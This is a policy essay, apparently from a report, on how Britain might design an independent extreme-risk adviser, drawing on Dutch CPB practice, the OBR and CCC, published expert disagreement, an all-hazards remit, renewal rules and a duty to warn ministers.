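The Dutch planning bureau, the CPB, analyses the election manifestos of parties that ask it to. Laura van Geest, its former director, told the Treasury Committee that parties must describe their policies in great detail and that the work takes months. She compared taking part to playing football against Germany, because a party can lose by doing badly but hardly ever wins. Parties that take part find it easier to agree on a coalition programme afterwards.

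An adviser that assesses every party's plans is less likely to seem to serve the government. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office, for example, costs opposition policies. But an official review of Britain's OBR, led by van Geest, advised against giving it this job because people in Britain feared it would make the OBR seem more partisan. Elmendorf said that campaign promises are rarely precise enough to cost. The assessor has to fill in the gaps, and each party will suspect it of doing so unfairly.

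Extreme risks would make those difficulties worse. Most manifestos contain little about solar storms, and an adviser who announced that a party had no plan for one would give its opponents a campaign point.

Another Dutch practice, the CPB's "Promising policies" booklets, would suit Britain better. These take ideas from research and public debate and estimate roughly what each would do. Van Geest said the trick is to include something for every type of party. A booklet on pandemics might include state stockpiles, prizes for companies that develop vaccines, stronger local health teams and tighter border checks. A party could take ideas from it without submitting its manifesto to anyone. Authors who need something for every party may include policies with little evidence behind them, so they would have to say clearly which ones those are.

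An extreme-risk adviser could also brief opposition leaders privately before an election, including on secret threats. A new government would then be less likely to treat the adviser as something inherited from its opponents. Ruth Curtice of the Resolution Foundation made a similar suggestion to the Treasury Committee, that the OBR might help parties preparing for government to see how it would cost their policies.

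Van Geest also warned about presentation. At the last Dutch election, the assessors replaced decimals with up and down arrows, and parties realised that a change of 0.1 or 0.2 was enough to earn an arrow. An adviser who rated the country's preparations red, amber or green would give ministers a similar reason to do just enough to change the colour.

### Publishing disagreement

Critics have accused expert bodies such as SAGE of hiding disagreement behind a consensus. An extreme-risk adviser could instead publish each member's estimate and the reasons for it. The Bank of England does something similar by publishing how each member of its rate-setting committee voted.

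In the example, five experts might put the yearly probability of the pandemic at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 1%. A minister who saw only the average, 0.44%, would think the programme was clearly worth buying. If she saw all five estimates, she would know that one expert thought it too expensive and another thought it would only break even. Opponents of the programme could then quote a member of the body instead of attacking the whole body.

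A minister could quote whichever expert suited her and appoint more like him, which is also a risk of the proposal to let OBR members dissent in public. Asking members to write down their estimates before they see any policy's costs would make it harder to work backwards from the answer they wanted.

### A range of hazards

The CCC advises on one subject, so a party that turns against climate policy has little reason to keep it. An adviser responsible for pandemics, solar storms, dam failures and attacks on the electricity grid would be harder to associate with one party's cause. The government already takes an "all hazards" approach to its own planning.

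Solar storms are a good example of a hazard that no political party treats as its own issue. The largest on record was in 1859, before anyone depended on satellites or a national grid. The House of Lords committee warned that another severe storm could disable transformers for weeks or months. Britain would probably have about 12 hours' notice, but would learn only in the last 15 to 30 minutes whether the impact would be severe.

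An adviser that also covered ordinary emergencies would build a record that people could check. The Cabinet Office lists a meningitis outbreak in Kent, three damaging storms and record June heat among the events of the past year. If the adviser gave 50 such events a 20% chance each and about ten of them happened, the public would have some reason to trust its method. This would still be weak evidence that it could judge the risk of a catastrophe nobody has seen, since an expert who judges storms well may not be able to judge engineered viruses.

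A wide remit has drawbacks. The adviser would need many kinds of specialist, and its knowledge of each hazard might be shallow. It would also have to compare very different harms to decide which hazards deserved attention first. And one contentious hazard could turn a party against the whole body. A dispute about laboratory regulation, for example, could deprive the country of advice on dams.

The adviser would also be one of many bodies working on resilience. The House of Lords' *Are we ready?*, which called for a Cabinet minister, counted dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to the others. Congress gave duplication as a reason for closing the Office of Technology Assessment, so a new British body should replace some of these groups rather than add to them.

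### Renewal and changes of remit

An advisory body that lasts indefinitely can drift from what voters want. American law makes most federal advisory committees expire after two years unless the government renews them. Renewal gives each new government a chance to endorse the body, and critics a regular chance to change its job without abolishing it.

Under a sunset clause, a government could close the adviser by doing nothing. The Knesset ended Israel's Commission for Future Generations in a similar way, by leaving its only post empty. It would be safer to hold an outside review every five years, as the Office for Budget Responsibility does, followed by a vote in Parliament. The adviser would continue unless MPs voted to end it. Holding the vote in the middle of a parliament would keep it away from an election campaign.

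Ministers can change a public body's remit without a vote, as they did with two institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI). Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to guard against foreign rules that burden American companies.

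Both institutes kept testing models for serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. "Safety" had come to suggest regulation to many politicians, so the new names may have helped the institutes survive. But no statute defined either institute's work, and ministers could drop subjects without asking legislators. Parliament could put an extreme-risk adviser's list of hazards in law and let ministers propose changes. A government that no longer wanted advice on one of those hazards would then have to publicly defend removing it.

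As with the OBR, MPs from several parties should be able to veto appointments and dismissals, and funding should cover several years at a time.

### The danger of being safe and ignored

An adviser who followed all these suggestions might avoid offending anyone but have no effect on policy. Some supporters of the idea want a much more confrontational body. One witness told the House of Lords committee that it should "communicate that aggressively with the media, stir it up politically" and hold ministers to its recommendations every year. A body that did this would get attention, but a party that disagreed with its recommendations would soon treat it as an opponent.

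The Dutch reduce this problem by dividing the work. Van Geest explained that if the spending limit is 200 and the government plans to spend 202, the CPB only reports the figures, and the State Council judges whether the excess is acceptable. An extreme-risk adviser could likewise publicize whether ministers had kept their promises without judging whether the promises were wise. A finding such as "Ministers promised enough masks for 90 days, and the warehouses hold enough for 40" would make the news without committing the adviser to any party's policy. Ministers would have to reply in public, as they do to the CCC's progress reports.

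A government could avoid this kind of criticism by promising very little, which is a strong reason for Parliament, and not ministers alone, to set the standard. But a government with a majority can usually get the standard it wants, so the adviser should also publish what a stricter standard would achieve and cost.

Advisers' silence on policy is hardest to justify when a disaster is close. An adviser on extreme risks should have a duty to analyse drastic measures as well as mild ones, even if no minister has asked, to avoid a repeat of the delay in modelling a lockdown in March 2020.

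The adviser should also have a duty to warn. Parliament could set a trigger, as it did for the OBR with the fiscal lock. The trigger might be a tenfold rise in the estimated chance of a pandemic within a year. The adviser would then have to tell MPs at once and set out the options and their costs. Ministers could still decide to wait, but they would have to explain that decision while they could still change it.
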